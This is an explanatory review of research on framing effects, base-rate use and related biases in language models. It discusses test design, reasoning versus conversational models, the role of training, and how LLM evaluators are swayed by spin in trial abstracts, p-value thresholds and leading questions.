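Suppose a model picks the certain option 60% of the time under gain wording and 40% of the time under loss wording. A gain run and a loss run will disagree 52% of the time, but two runs of the same prompt will disagree 48% of the time. A researcher who ran each prompt once and reported that wording changed 52% of the answers would mostly be reporting random variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues accounted for this variation by also comparing runs of identical prompts, and they found far more disagreement between frames than between identical prompts.

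The direction of the changes also helps separate framing from noise. In the same example, 36% of pairs switch from the certain option to the gamble under loss wording and 16% switch the other way, which gives the framing gap of 20 points. Noise alone would produce equal numbers of both. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) likewise distinguishes framing, which pushes answers in a particular direction, from general prompt sensitivity, which makes them unstable. A consistent push can also go against the human direction, so the reversed effects that Kraishan found aren't noise either.

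More runs don't help if the gap comes from some difference between the two texts other than framing. Checking for that requires testing paraphrases. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, GPT-4o-mini's gap differed by 35 to 48 points between paraphrases, even when the model could read more about the options.

### The order and format of the answers

Some models choose an option because of where it appears. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) asked models to finish sentences such as one in which Tommy takes a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones. They measured the probability each model gave each colour as the next word. The correct probability for red is just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

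GPT-4o was far too confident, though red is at least the better guess. Lovering and colleagues used 165,000 marble problems, with every pair of colours in both orders and with many different counts. GPT-4o-mini often chose the colour that came first in the prompt, whatever the counts were, and Llama-3.1-8B often chose the second. A single prompt couldn't have revealed this, because the first colour might also be the more common one.

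The colours also mattered. When the prompt listed purple before white, GPT-4o-mini put nearly all its probability on purple in every case. When white came first, it chose the more common colour 99 times out of 100. A researcher who tested only prompts with white first would have concluded that GPT-4o-mini uses the numbers.

Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025) reports that the team later ran 10,000 new marble problems on each of several newer models. GPT-4.1-mini almost always chose the first colour. GPT-5.2, with reasoning off, always chose the more common one, so it was overconfident, but its choices didn't depend on the order of the colours. All these results concern the next word after a short sentence. A model that reasons before it answers may do better.

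In a framing test, a preference for the first option can hide a bias or create the appearance of one. Suppose a model picks the first option in half of its runs regardless of content, and has a framing gap of 40 points in the other half. If the options are in random order, the measured gap is 20 points. If the certain option comes first under gain wording and second under loss wording, the measured gap is 70 points. Random order prevents this false increase but still understates the 40-point gap by 20 points. Reporting the results for each order separately helps because it shows how strongly position affects the model.

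The answer format causes other problems. Avena and colleagues used mostly open questions because a list of answers can hint at the right method, and models did worse without the list. Models can also misread numbered scales. In Kraishan's study, one version of Qwen3 gave a quantity such as a percentage instead of an option number in 7.2% of its answers. Some models refuse to answer, as Llama 2 70B did in 42% of Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's runs. If a model refused more often when the prompt mentioned deaths, the remaining answers would not be comparable, so researchers should count refusals separately for each frame.

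### When the wording itself is information

A framing test assumes that its two wordings tell the reader the same thing. Sher and McKenzie (2006) question this assumption in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*. "85% survive" and "15% die" are logically equivalent, because each implies the other. They are information equivalent only if they also give the listener the same relevant information. They may not do so, because speakers don't choose their words at random.

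*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples of how a speaker's choice of frame can carry information. People are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full. In one experiment, people describing a research team's record to a manager were more likely to mention its successes, rather than its failures, if they had read that the team was impressive. A manager who hears about successes can therefore reasonably infer something good about the team beyond the numbers.

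The same Bayes' rule that gives the answer to the mammography problem shows how much a listener could learn. Suppose half of new treatments are better than the standard one. Doctors describe the better ones by their survival rate 80% of the time, and the others by their survival rate 40% of the time. For a patient who hears a survival rate, the probability that the treatment is better than the standard one is

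$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 67\%$$

We would expect a patient to rate a treatment more highly when told that its survival rate is 75% than when told that its mortality rate is 25%, even though the survival rate is the same in both cases.

There is also evidence that framing effects can come from understanding language well. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which implies that boys set the standard. People who were better at spotting such implications were more likely to be influenced by them. Language models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up the same conventions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives this as one reason models may respond differently to prompts with the same literal meaning.

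This argument excuses only some framing effects, and it works best when someone who knows more than the listener has chosen how to describe a single thing. McKenzie and colleagues say that nobody has established it for choices like the disease problem, where both programmes have the same frame. The argument would explain the usual result only if the word "saved" were a reason to prefer the certain programme to the gamble, and it isn't clear why it would be. It is similarly hard to apply to GPT-4's answers in Wang and Redelmeier's lung-cancer case, because the case described both treatments by survival or both by mortality.

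A framing effect is also harder to excuse when the person asking for advice chose the words. Someone who writes that a startup has a 40% chance of not paying off may be feeling pessimistic, but the odds are the same as if they had written that it has a 60% chance of paying off.

Researchers can test whether a model answers two versions of a question differently because it infers unstated facts from the wording. They can add the missing facts to both versions, such as the survival rate of the standard treatment, or tell the model that a coin toss decided the wording. If the gap between the answers disappears, the model was probably making such an inference, but if the gap remains, that inference doesn't explain it.

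Another criticism of the disease problem is that "200 people will be saved" can mean "at least 200". McKenzie and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Kühberger in which the framing effect disappeared when the certain option also included the statement that 400 people would not be saved. They doubt that this reading explains the whole effect, because gambles with money also produce framing effects, and the "at least" reading seems implausible there.

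The other argument is that some choices have no best answer. If two programmes save the same number of people on average, someone who cares only about that average can choose either one, and choose differently each time. Many people accept such inconsistency, although Kahneman and Tversky reported that people want their answers to agree. In two experiments from 1993, only 69% and 47% of the people who had shown a framing effect on the disease problem said afterwards that the two versions should be treated alike.

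This defence is less reassuring for a model that advises many people, because the wording would still decide who gets which advice.

### What a sound test needs

A sound test uses new scenarios, with different numbers and a different structure from the famous problems, and doesn't name the experiment. Researchers can also ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether it recognises the problem. Every scenario should appear in both frames with the same background facts, along with at least one paraphrase of each version. Researchers should also randomise the order of the options and run each prompt several times.

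The margin of error should then reflect the number of scenarios, not just the number of runs. Let $J$ be the number of scenarios, $n$ the number of runs per frame in each, and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the true gap from one scenario to another. The standard error of the average gap is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{J} + \frac{q_1(1-q_1) + q_2(1-q_2)}{nJ}}$$

More runs shrink only the second term. The table compares three ways to use 240 runs, assuming that $\tau$ is 25 points and that the model picks each option about half the time.

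| Scenarios | Runs per frame in each | 95% margin, counting only runs | 95% margin, counting scenarios too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 13 points | 28 points |
| 40 | 3 | 13 points | 15 points |
| 120 | 1 | 13 points | 13 points |

Forty scenarios with three runs each are nearly as precise as 120 with one, and the repeats also make it possible to measure noise.

Published tests differ in how well they show whether a result would hold for new scenarios. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge that their intervals mainly reflect variation between runs. Their results also depend on how much weight each scenario gets. When they included the paraphrases, which gave the original scenarios three times the weight of the mirrored ones, the number of gaps small enough to meet their 10-point standard rose from 2 to 6. Kraishan made 12,350 calls to models, but only five of the scenarios tested framing,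 so the analysis treats those scenarios as five observations. Zhang and colleagues calculated their interval, 30.5% to 34.4% of recommendations changed, by resampling their 240 scenarios, so it is a better guide to what would happen with new scenarios of the same kind.

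## Do larger models and reasoning models escape these biases?

Larger models and reasoning models make fewer mistakes on problems with a correct answer, but wording can still sway them on problems without one. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, while conversational models answer directly. Studies comparing the two seem to contradict each other, partly because "framing" means different things in different studies.

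### Winning and losing the same gamble

The best-known evidence in favour of reasoning models comes from Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik's *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026). They gave 20 models and 360 Americans three pairs of options, each in a version about winning money and a version about losing it. In one pair, the choice was between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain gain of 3,500. The losing version turned both amounts into losses. The gamble wins or loses 4,000 on average, so someone who cares only about the average payoff should take it when winning and avoid it when losing.

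The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose much as someone who goes by the average payoff would, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. The correlations were below 0.5 for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaved as conversational models. The human participants' correlation was only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend not to go by the average payoff.

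Ge and colleagues also report that the frame hardly affected the reasoning models and affected the conversational models more than it affected people. Their measure, frame consistency, is

$$1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \Bigl| p_{\text{gain}}(x) - \bigl(1 - p_{\text{loss}}(x)\bigr) \Bigr|$$

Here $X$ is the set of situations tested, and $|X|$ is its size. Each situation is one pair of options in one order with one style of answer. The model picks a particular option, such as the gamble, with frequency $p_{\text{gain}}$ when the money is won and $p_{\text{loss}}$ when it is lost. A model scores 1 if its preferences reverse exactly when winning becomes losing.

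That reversal is correct for someone who maximises the average payoff, but other ways of choosing also produce it. The table shows the formula applied to the 5,000 gamble.

| Way of choosing | Takes the gamble when winning | Takes the gamble when losing | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average payoff | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Like the students in the disease problem | 28% | 78% | 0.94 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 1 |
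| Always the certain amount | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always the first option, with the gamble first | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Tversky and Kahneman's students, with their framing gap of 50 points, would score 0.94. Someone who always chose the safe option would score 0, although being cautious is not inconsistent. This may explain why people seemed less sensitive to the frame than conversational models, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues. The last row shows that the order of the options strongly influenced the conversational models, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the frame may have been a preference for one position in the list.

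A deeper problem is that winning 5,000 and losing 5,000 are different outcomes, not two descriptions of the same one. A true loss version of the first choice would give the player 5,000 and then offer a 20% chance of losing all of it or a certain loss of 1,500. The options would then be an 80% chance of keeping 5,000 or a certain 3,500, as in the winning version, so a consistent player would make the same choice both times.

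Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models favor the option with the better average payoff, whether they face gains or losses. They did not test whether this also protects the models from true framing effects.

When the researchers also replaced the stated probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs, the conversational models' choices changed greatly. The choices of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed much less, but those of most of the smaller open reasoning models changed a lot. Not all of these changes are errors. In the pair of gambles closest in value, the expected payoffs are 33 and 32.64. With 20 payoffs from each, the standard error of the difference is about 15, so a model that averaged both lists perfectly would still pick the worse gamble almost half the time.

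### Probabilities that add up

A model could also resist framing by recognising that a 60% chance of success is a 40% chance of failure. GPT-5 seems to be good at this. For *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked it how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden were to win various states in the 2020 US presidential election. It answered 78 questions in the role of each of 553 Americans who had taken the same survey before the election.

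The probabilities that Trump wins Ohio and that Biden wins Ohio should add up to 100%. GPT-5's totals were off by 0.004 percentage points on average, and people's by about 25 points. But GPT-5 broke another rule of probability in 18.8% of its judgments about two events happening together, by rating the combination as more likely than one of the events alone. People did so in 58.5% of theirs.

GPT-5's totals may have been near-perfect because its context included its seven most recent answers. The survey began with six questions about single events, one for each candidate in each of three states. When GPT-5 estimated Biden's chances in Ohio, its estimate for Trump was still there, so it could subtract that from 100. A framing test puts the two versions of a question in separate conversations, so the model can't use one answer to work out the other.

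A model whose probabilities always add up to 100% can still give different advice depending on whether the prompt states the chance of success or the chance of failure. In Zhang and colleagues' study of everyday advice, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each changed a third of their recommendations between gain and loss wording. The models may have given more weight to a failure when the prompt mentioned it. That is more likely than trouble with the arithmetic, because converting "60% chance of success" into "40% chance of failure" takes one subtraction.

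### More reasoning, same bias

Kraishan compared reasoning models with their closest non-reasoning counterparts. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were each tested with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning can't be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 or the reasoning version of Qwen3, so Kraishan compared them with DeepSeek-V3 and the standard Qwen3. The test used 30 management decisions, five for each of six biases, including framing, anchoring and loss aversion. The models answered each decision in two versions, a control and one with the biasing element, ten times per setting, for a total of 12,350 calls.

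Each answer was a position on a scale of 7 or 11 options. Kraishan calculated the bias on each item as

$$s = k \times \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n - 1}$$

where $\mu_T$ is the average answer with the biasing element, $\mu_C$ is the average answer to the control and $n$ is the number of options. The factor $k$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction people show. The size of $s$, ignoring its sign, measures how much the irrelevant element mattered.

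The reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts. Their average bias was 0.031 larger (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074). The averages in each group were mostly between 0.24 and 0.30, so the interval allows a reduction of at most about 4%. This result combines all six biases, so the reasoning models could still be less prone to framing effects alone.

Kraishan also measured how long the models reasoned, counting tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. This turned out to be necessary, because the limits set in the requests were a poor guide:

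| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens under each of the three limits, so recording only the limits would have wrongly suggested that it reasoned at three different lengths. Using the measured lengths, Kraishan found no model whose bias reliably shrank as it reasoned more. In Claude and GPT-5.1, more reasoning moved the scores slightly further from the human direction. But all the reasoning was fairly short, so the study provides little evidence about models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens.

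When the framing changed, all seven models shifted their answers in the opposite direction to people. The average score was −0.336, which is about two steps on a seven-point scale. The answers still depended on the wording, so the models were not resistant to framing, but a test that counted only human-like shifts would have missed this effect.

The result was statistically significant even with only five framing items, but it depends on how the answers were scored. Some benchmark items list the answers in reverse order in the second version, and a label marks these items so that researchers can flip the answers back. If that label were wrong, a model that picked the eighth of 11 options both times would have one answer flipped to the fourth, which would look like a shift of 0.4. Kraishan applied the labels as the benchmark specifies, and there is no sign that they are wrong. But the study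 that introduced the benchmark reported human-like biases, so it would be useful to check the five items by hand.

### Why the results conflict

GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 took part in both Ge and colleagues' study and Kraishan's, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. The tasks differ in several ways:

| Task | Separate problems | Can the model calculate the better option? | Effect of the frame on reasoning models |
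|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles for money | 3 | Yes | Almost none |
| Management decisions | 5 on framing | No | Clear, opposite to people |
| Everyday advice | 240 | No | Clear, mostly towards caution |

The small number of problems can't explain the conflict either. The study with the most problems found an effect in reasoning models, and the study that found almost no effect used only three pairs of gambles.

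Whether a model escapes these biases seems to depend mostly on whether it can calculate an answer. A calculation settles the choice between gambles with different expected values, but not the choice in Chandramouli and Gernand's outbreak scenario, where the options have equal expected values. A management decision may give the model nothing to calculate.

A larger study of older models supports this explanation. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on eight biases. One framing example is a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. A single subtraction shows that the first surgeon is better, with 89% of patients surviving. The researchers scored each model by the share of its answers that did not show the bias. On framing, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-preview scored 0.85 and the small Phi-3.5-mini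 scored 0.26. But Phi-4, which has no separate reasoning phase, scored 0.82, so a capable model may not need one for problems this simple. According to Kraishan, the reasoning models in this study resisted framing better than other models but had no comparable advantage on the other biases.

Reasoning models also did well in *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), which tested whether an emotional story changes high-stakes, rule-based decisions. The story made no difference in any of the nine scenarios for OpenAI's o3-mini or DeepSeek-R1. However, the intervals for the overall effect were about 10 points either way, and many answers were unusable because they didn't follow the required format. Adding an emotional story also differs from gain-loss framing. Still, the result fits the idea that irrelevant details matter less when a rule settles the answer.

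Zhang and colleagues' prompts ask for advice rather than a choice, but they also leave out the payoffs, so the model can't calculate an average return. This makes the effects of the two differences hard to separate. A researcher could test them by adding payoffs to the startup question. For example, the $8,000 investment could have a 60% chance of returning $20,000 and otherwise return nothing, which gives an average return of $12,000. A cautious adviser might still say no because the person has only $20,000 in savings, but should say no under both wordings. If the model's advice still changed with the wording, missing payoffs could not be the only cause.

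Finally, the models in the advice study may not have been reasoning much. GPT-5 reasons at a medium level by default, as Imannezhad and colleagues note, but Zhang and colleagues capped most models' output at 1,500 tokens. They allowed Qwen3-VL-235B 8,192 tokens because it prints its reasoning. It changed its recommendations least often of the seven models, but still did so more than a fifth of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its recommendations almost as rarely under the lower cap. Kraishan's comparisons of the same model with reasoning on and off are better evidence, and reasoning didn't help there.

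Reasoning helps models use base rates when the prompt supplies the numbers, as in Filbry and colleagues' protein experiments. Those problems have a correct answer, and working through more steps gives a model more chances to reach it.

### Two effects of size

Larger models are not always more rational. *Behavioral Economics of AI*, by Bini, Cong and two colleagues, tested 12 models from 2022 to 2024 on 16 questions from psychology, with 100 runs of each. Six questions were about preferences, such as which gamble to take, and ten were about beliefs, such as how much to trust a small sample. The researchers classified each answer as rational, human-like (the usual human error), or neither.

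The best models did very well on beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. But on preferences, larger or newer models answered more like humans. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one.

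The same pattern holds across all four model families. The table shows how the share of each kind of answer changed, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model instead of older | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Larger model instead of smaller | −33 | +22 | +24 | −16 |

The 22-point rise with size is not statistically significant, so the evidence that larger models are more human-like is weaker than the evidence that newer ones are. The size comparison is also imperfect. The researchers treat GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, but OpenAI hasn't published either model's size, and GPT-4o scores slightly higher on the general knowledge test they cite.

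One of the preference questions is a true gain-loss pair. In the first version, you receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the certain option leaves you with $1,500, and the gamble leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000. In all 100 runs, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second. Llama 3 70B took the certain option in both versions in every run.

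The three models saw both versions in the same prompt and still gave conflicting answers. However, the prompt told them to treat the scenarios as completely separate, and its answer format put the choice before the explanation, so they couldn't work through the problem before choosing. The options also have the same average payoff, so calculating it wouldn't have favoured either one.

A human-like answer is not always a mistake. Another of the six questions tests for ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones, which all four of the largest models showed in every run. The researchers count this preference as irrational because it violates expected utility theory, the standard economic model of choice under risk, but some people would defend it on reflection. Choosing differently in the gain and loss versions of the same question is harder to defend, because the final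 amounts are identical.

Other studies find that size mostly helps, at least on problems with an answer to work out. On Li and Rui's witness problem, the strongest models did far better than the small or older ones. Knipper and colleagues found less bias in models with more than 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. How much less is unclear, because the paper gives 39.5% both as the share of cases in which size helped and as the largest reduction. Among the open models that Ge and colleagues tested, the larger ones were closer both to people and to the best average payoff. But size mattered less than the type of model, since a 30-billion-parameter reasoning version of Qwen3 did better on both counts than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

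### What training contributes

Bini and colleagues conjecture that the two trends have different causes. Newer and larger models may become more human-like on preferences because their developers rely more on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kinds they like. If people like cautious advice about gains, the model may learn to give it. The improvement on beliefs may come from more training data and computing power, which help a model learn statistical facts. All 12 models had some training from human feedback, so the study can't compare models with and without it.

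*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns from examples to follow requests. Biases were stronger in the tuned models, which included Flan-T5, Mistral-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The study didn't test framing, but one of these biases was the certainty effect, the extra appeal of a guaranteed outcome, which may contribute to framing effects when one option is certain.

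Instruction tuning may only bring out tendencies that a model already has. To test this, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and on each other's. They tuned each model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds, and measured 32 biases, including framing, in every version.

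Biases were more alike in models that shared the same pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to continue ordinary text, than in models tuned on the same examples. This suggests that the examples weren't the main cause. Random settings made a small difference. Tuning also didn't always push biases in the same direction. In the original versions of the two models, the certainty effect grew from 0.09 to 0.17 in T5 after tuning, but went from zero to −0.13 in OLMo, the opposite of the human pattern. The finding about pretraining concerns the overall pattern of biases, so framing could be an exception.

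Ge and colleagues compared open models from the same family to find out why reasoning and conversational models differ. The versions trained for mathematical reasoning consistently chose the option with the better average payoff more often, and the researchers conclude that this training is the key factor.

One of their pairs complicates that conclusion. The conversational version of Olmo-3-7B began its instruction tuning from a copy of the reasoning version, so it had already been through the first stage of reasoning training. After further training on conversational examples, it chose less decisively and less predictably than the reasoning version, so having learned to reason was not enough. It may matter whether the model still works through the problem before it answers, but Ge and colleagues didn't test this separately.

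The Olmo models also help test the human-feedback conjecture, because Ge and colleagues tested them after each stage of training. One stage, similar in purpose to learning from human feedback, trains the model on pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other. This stage had no systematic effect on the models' choices between gambles. The result is slight evidence against the conjecture, limited to models with at most 32 billion parameters and to three pairs of gambles.

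## What happens when such a model evaluates numerical claims?

The way numbers are presented can change a model's verdict on a numerical claim, even if the model can do the statistics itself. A model evaluator, often called an LLM judge, is a language model that rates, checks or grades claims or texts. Few experiments have given evaluators the same result in two numerical formats, so most of the evidence comes from related tests involving slanted medical abstracts, borderline statistical results, leading questions and fact-checking.

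### Trial abstracts with and without spin

Spin is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the trial's results justify. For example, researchers might stress a subgroup of patients who did well and pass over the main outcome, which showed no clear benefit. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that about 60% of abstracts contain spin when the trial's main result isn't statistically significant.

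Researchers tested 22 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several models trained on medical text, on 30 pairs of abstracts about cancer trials. None of the trials found a statistically significant effect of the treatment on any main outcome. One abstract in each pair contained spin. In the other, researchers from an earlier study had removed the spin while keeping the length about the same. Both versions used labels such as "treatment A" instead of drug names.

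The models read each abstract and rated how likely treatment A was to benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely). Clinicians and cancer researchers had answered the same question in the earlier study, and spin had raised their ratings by 0.71 points. Spin raised the models' ratings by 3.38 points on average, and it swayed all 22 models more than it had swayed the experts.

One pair of abstracts describes a breast cancer trial in which the cancer progressed at 0.92 times the rate with treatment A as with treatment B (95% interval 0.74 to 1.14). The abstract with spin concludes that A was "at least as effective" as B, and the rewritten one that it was "not more effective". The trial doesn't establish either conclusion, because the interval is wide enough for A to be better, worse or the same.

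The two abstracts also report somewhat different results. The rewritten one omits a secondary outcome that slightly favoured A and adds the death rates, which were 35.4% with A and 33.5% with B. Some of the 3.38-point difference may therefore be a reasonable response to different information. The rating question is also vague, because a drug that is only as good as an existing one can still benefit patients.

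Both groups read the same pairs, so neither problem explains why the models' ratings moved almost five times as far as the experts'. The experts may have been more suspicious. When the abstract contained spin, they rated the trials as less rigorous and less important, although they still rated the treatment as slightly more beneficial.

Yun and colleagues then repeated the test with 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. This time GPT-4o removed the spin, and the average shift was 1.99 points. GPT-4o may have left some spin in, which would make the shift look smaller. No experts rated these abstracts for comparison.

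Summarising an abstract doesn't remove the spin. All 22 models rewrote the cancer abstracts in language for a ten-year-old, and three models then rated the treatments from these summaries alone. Ratings were higher when the original abstract contained spin, by 2.47 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.59 for GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 for OpenBioLLM 70B. The size of the increase depended much more on which model rated the treatments than on which model wrote the summary. No people rated the summaries, so we don't know how much they would mislead a patient.

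### Why spotting a slant isn't enough

Many of these models could recognise spin when asked. On average, they correctly judged whether an abstract contained spin 67% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 58 of the 60 abstracts (97%). Six models scored above 80%, yet spin generally swayed even these six more than it swayed the experts.

Detecting spin and discounting it are separate abilities. The detection prompt explained what spin is and how authors create it, and the model only had to answer yes or no. To discount spin, a model has to look for it without being told to, estimate how much it has raised the rating, and subtract that amount. GPT-4o Mini gave one treatment a 7 after reading the abstract with spin and a 3 after reading the one without. A model that knows the first abstract contains spin has a reason to go below 7, but it still has to work out whether the rating should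 be 6, 3 or 1.

The rating prompt also required only a number, so a model couldn't note that the abstract was slanted before choosing its rating. GPT-4o behaved similarly in Li and Rui's experiment, where it could apply Bayes' rule but often did so only when the prompt's wording called for a calculation. An evaluator's high score on a spin-detection test is therefore weak evidence that spin doesn't affect its ratings.

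### Just above and just below 0.05

Statistical significance is itself a way of presenting evidence, because it turns a continuous measure into two categories. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatments were equally good. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, tested whether models treat results on either side of the threshold for statistical significance as different in kind. They used 12 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one question, 52% of patients recovered with drug A and 44% with drug B. The models had to say whether a new patient's chance of recovery would be higher with A, lower with A or the same with both, or whether this couldn't be determined.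 Each model answered 100 times for each of several p-values.

If nothing else is known about the drugs, the probability that A is better is roughly

$$1 - \frac{p}{2}$$

which is 97.55% when $p$ is 0.049 and 97.45% when $p$ is 0.051. A sensible reader would treat these results as practically identical. But ten of the 12 models changed their answers at the 0.05 line, Claude 3 Sonnet did so to a lesser degree, and only Claude 3 Haiku did well. "Cannot be determined" is defensible at either p-value, because 97% isn't certainty. The mistake is to give that answer at 0.051 and not at 0.049.

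The models did better when asked which drug they would advise doctors to prescribe, and GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3 Haiku all did well. Academic researchers had shown the same pattern in earlier studies, where their answers changed sharply at 0.05, but less so for advice than for predictions.

In another question, one group of patients lived 8.2 months on average and the other 7.5, and the models only had to say which average was higher. The p-value is irrelevant to this comparison, but Claude 3 Sonnet answered that the averages were no different in 1,566 of about 3,000 runs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 770. Most models did better when each answer began with a reminder that it concerned only the patients in the study.

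When McShane and colleagues gave the models the American Statistical Association's warning against basing conclusions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, the models did no better and arguably worse. The researchers suggest that the warning may have drawn more attention to the threshold. The newer reasoning model o3 Mini also changed its predictions and advice when the p-value crossed 0.05.

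A writer can exploit such a threshold without changing the data. The abstract that GPT-4o Mini rated 7, about screening for precancerous cells, reported that adding treatment A raised the detection rate from 11.4% to 14.4% in one subgroup, with a one-sided p-value of 0.035. A one-sided test counts only differences in the expected direction, which usually halves the p-value. The more common two-sided test would have given about 0.07, which is above the threshold. Among all the women, the rates were 19.9% and 21.8%, with a p-value of 0.143.

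### Leading questions about the same trials

The wording of a person's question can also affect a model's evaluation. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, medical questions together with the abstracts of the relevant trials. The questions came in positive and negative versions, such as "How effective is meditation therapy for anxiety disorders?" and "How ineffective is meditation therapy for anxiety disorders?" Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each answer by whether it reported that the trials had found the outcome to be higher, lower, the same or uncertain with the treatment. The classification should be the same for both versions, because the trials' findings don't depend on the question.

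When a model answered the same positively worded question twice, its two answers agreed about the trials 76.2% of the time. When one question was worded positively and the other negatively, the answers agreed 72.0% of the time. Most of the disagreement was therefore ordinary variation between runs, and the change in wording added only 4.2 percentage points.

Those 4.2 points of extra disagreement may understate the effect of negative wording. If answers to both versions are equally erratic, the extra disagreement equals the square of the shift between them, as with the gain and loss runs discussed earlier. Since 0.042 is about 0.2 squared, negative wording could have moved about 20% of the answers on every question from one conclusion to another. It could also have completely reversed the conclusion on about 4% of the questions and had no effect on the rest, which would give the same average.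 The comparison repeated only the positive questions, so if negative questions produce more erratic answers, part of the 4.2 points is noise.

The gap was wider in conversations of four messages, where agreement fell from 78.4% to 70.7%. In these conversations, the person also mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, which were favourable in one version and unfavourable in the other. These details go beyond framing because they add evidence, though such weak evidence shouldn't change a model's account of what the trials found.

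Someone who checked only that the citations were relevant would not have noticed this inconsistency in the conclusions. Answers to opposite questions overlapped almost as much in the articles they cited as answers to identical questions did, and their overall wording was about as similar.

*FramingQA* (2026) tested nine models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters on questions that contained a correct or incorrect assumption, each in many phrasings. It found that a model can have high average accuracy but almost no consistency across phrasings. Depending on how strict the consistency measure is, independent errors could explain part of this. A model that is right 90% of the time, independently on each phrasing, would get all of 30 phrasings right only about 4% of the time.

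### Judging another person's reasoning

A model may use a base rate correctly and still give a low rating to a person who does the same. Vitali and Banaji tested this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by repeating an experiment that Banaji and two colleagues had run with people.

Each model went through 840 conversations. The scenario in the first part involved a man and a woman who worked for the same airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. The model estimated the probability that the man was the pilot, then estimated it again after being told that one of the two had spoken to air traffic control. Both models initially rated the man as more likely to be the pilot, and favored him more strongly than people did. They then updated their estimates roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

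After some unrelated trivia, the same conversation turned to a man and a woman who had both performed surgery. "Person X" said that the man was more likely to be a doctor than the woman. Each model rated this statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice. People's median ratings were between 3 and 4. GPT-4o's median was 2 on every scale, and Claude's was 1.

In a related experiment, the models could send Person X up to 30 cents of imaginary money. Claude typically sent 15 cents when Person X considered the man and the woman equally likely to be doctors, and nothing when Person X considered the man more likely. GPT-4o sent about 15 cents either way, so its low ratings didn't carry over to its decisions about money.

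Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy. They consider the objection that a model may have inferred that Person X was prejudiced rather than reasoning from statistics. They reply that the model had just made an equivalent judgment in the same conversation.

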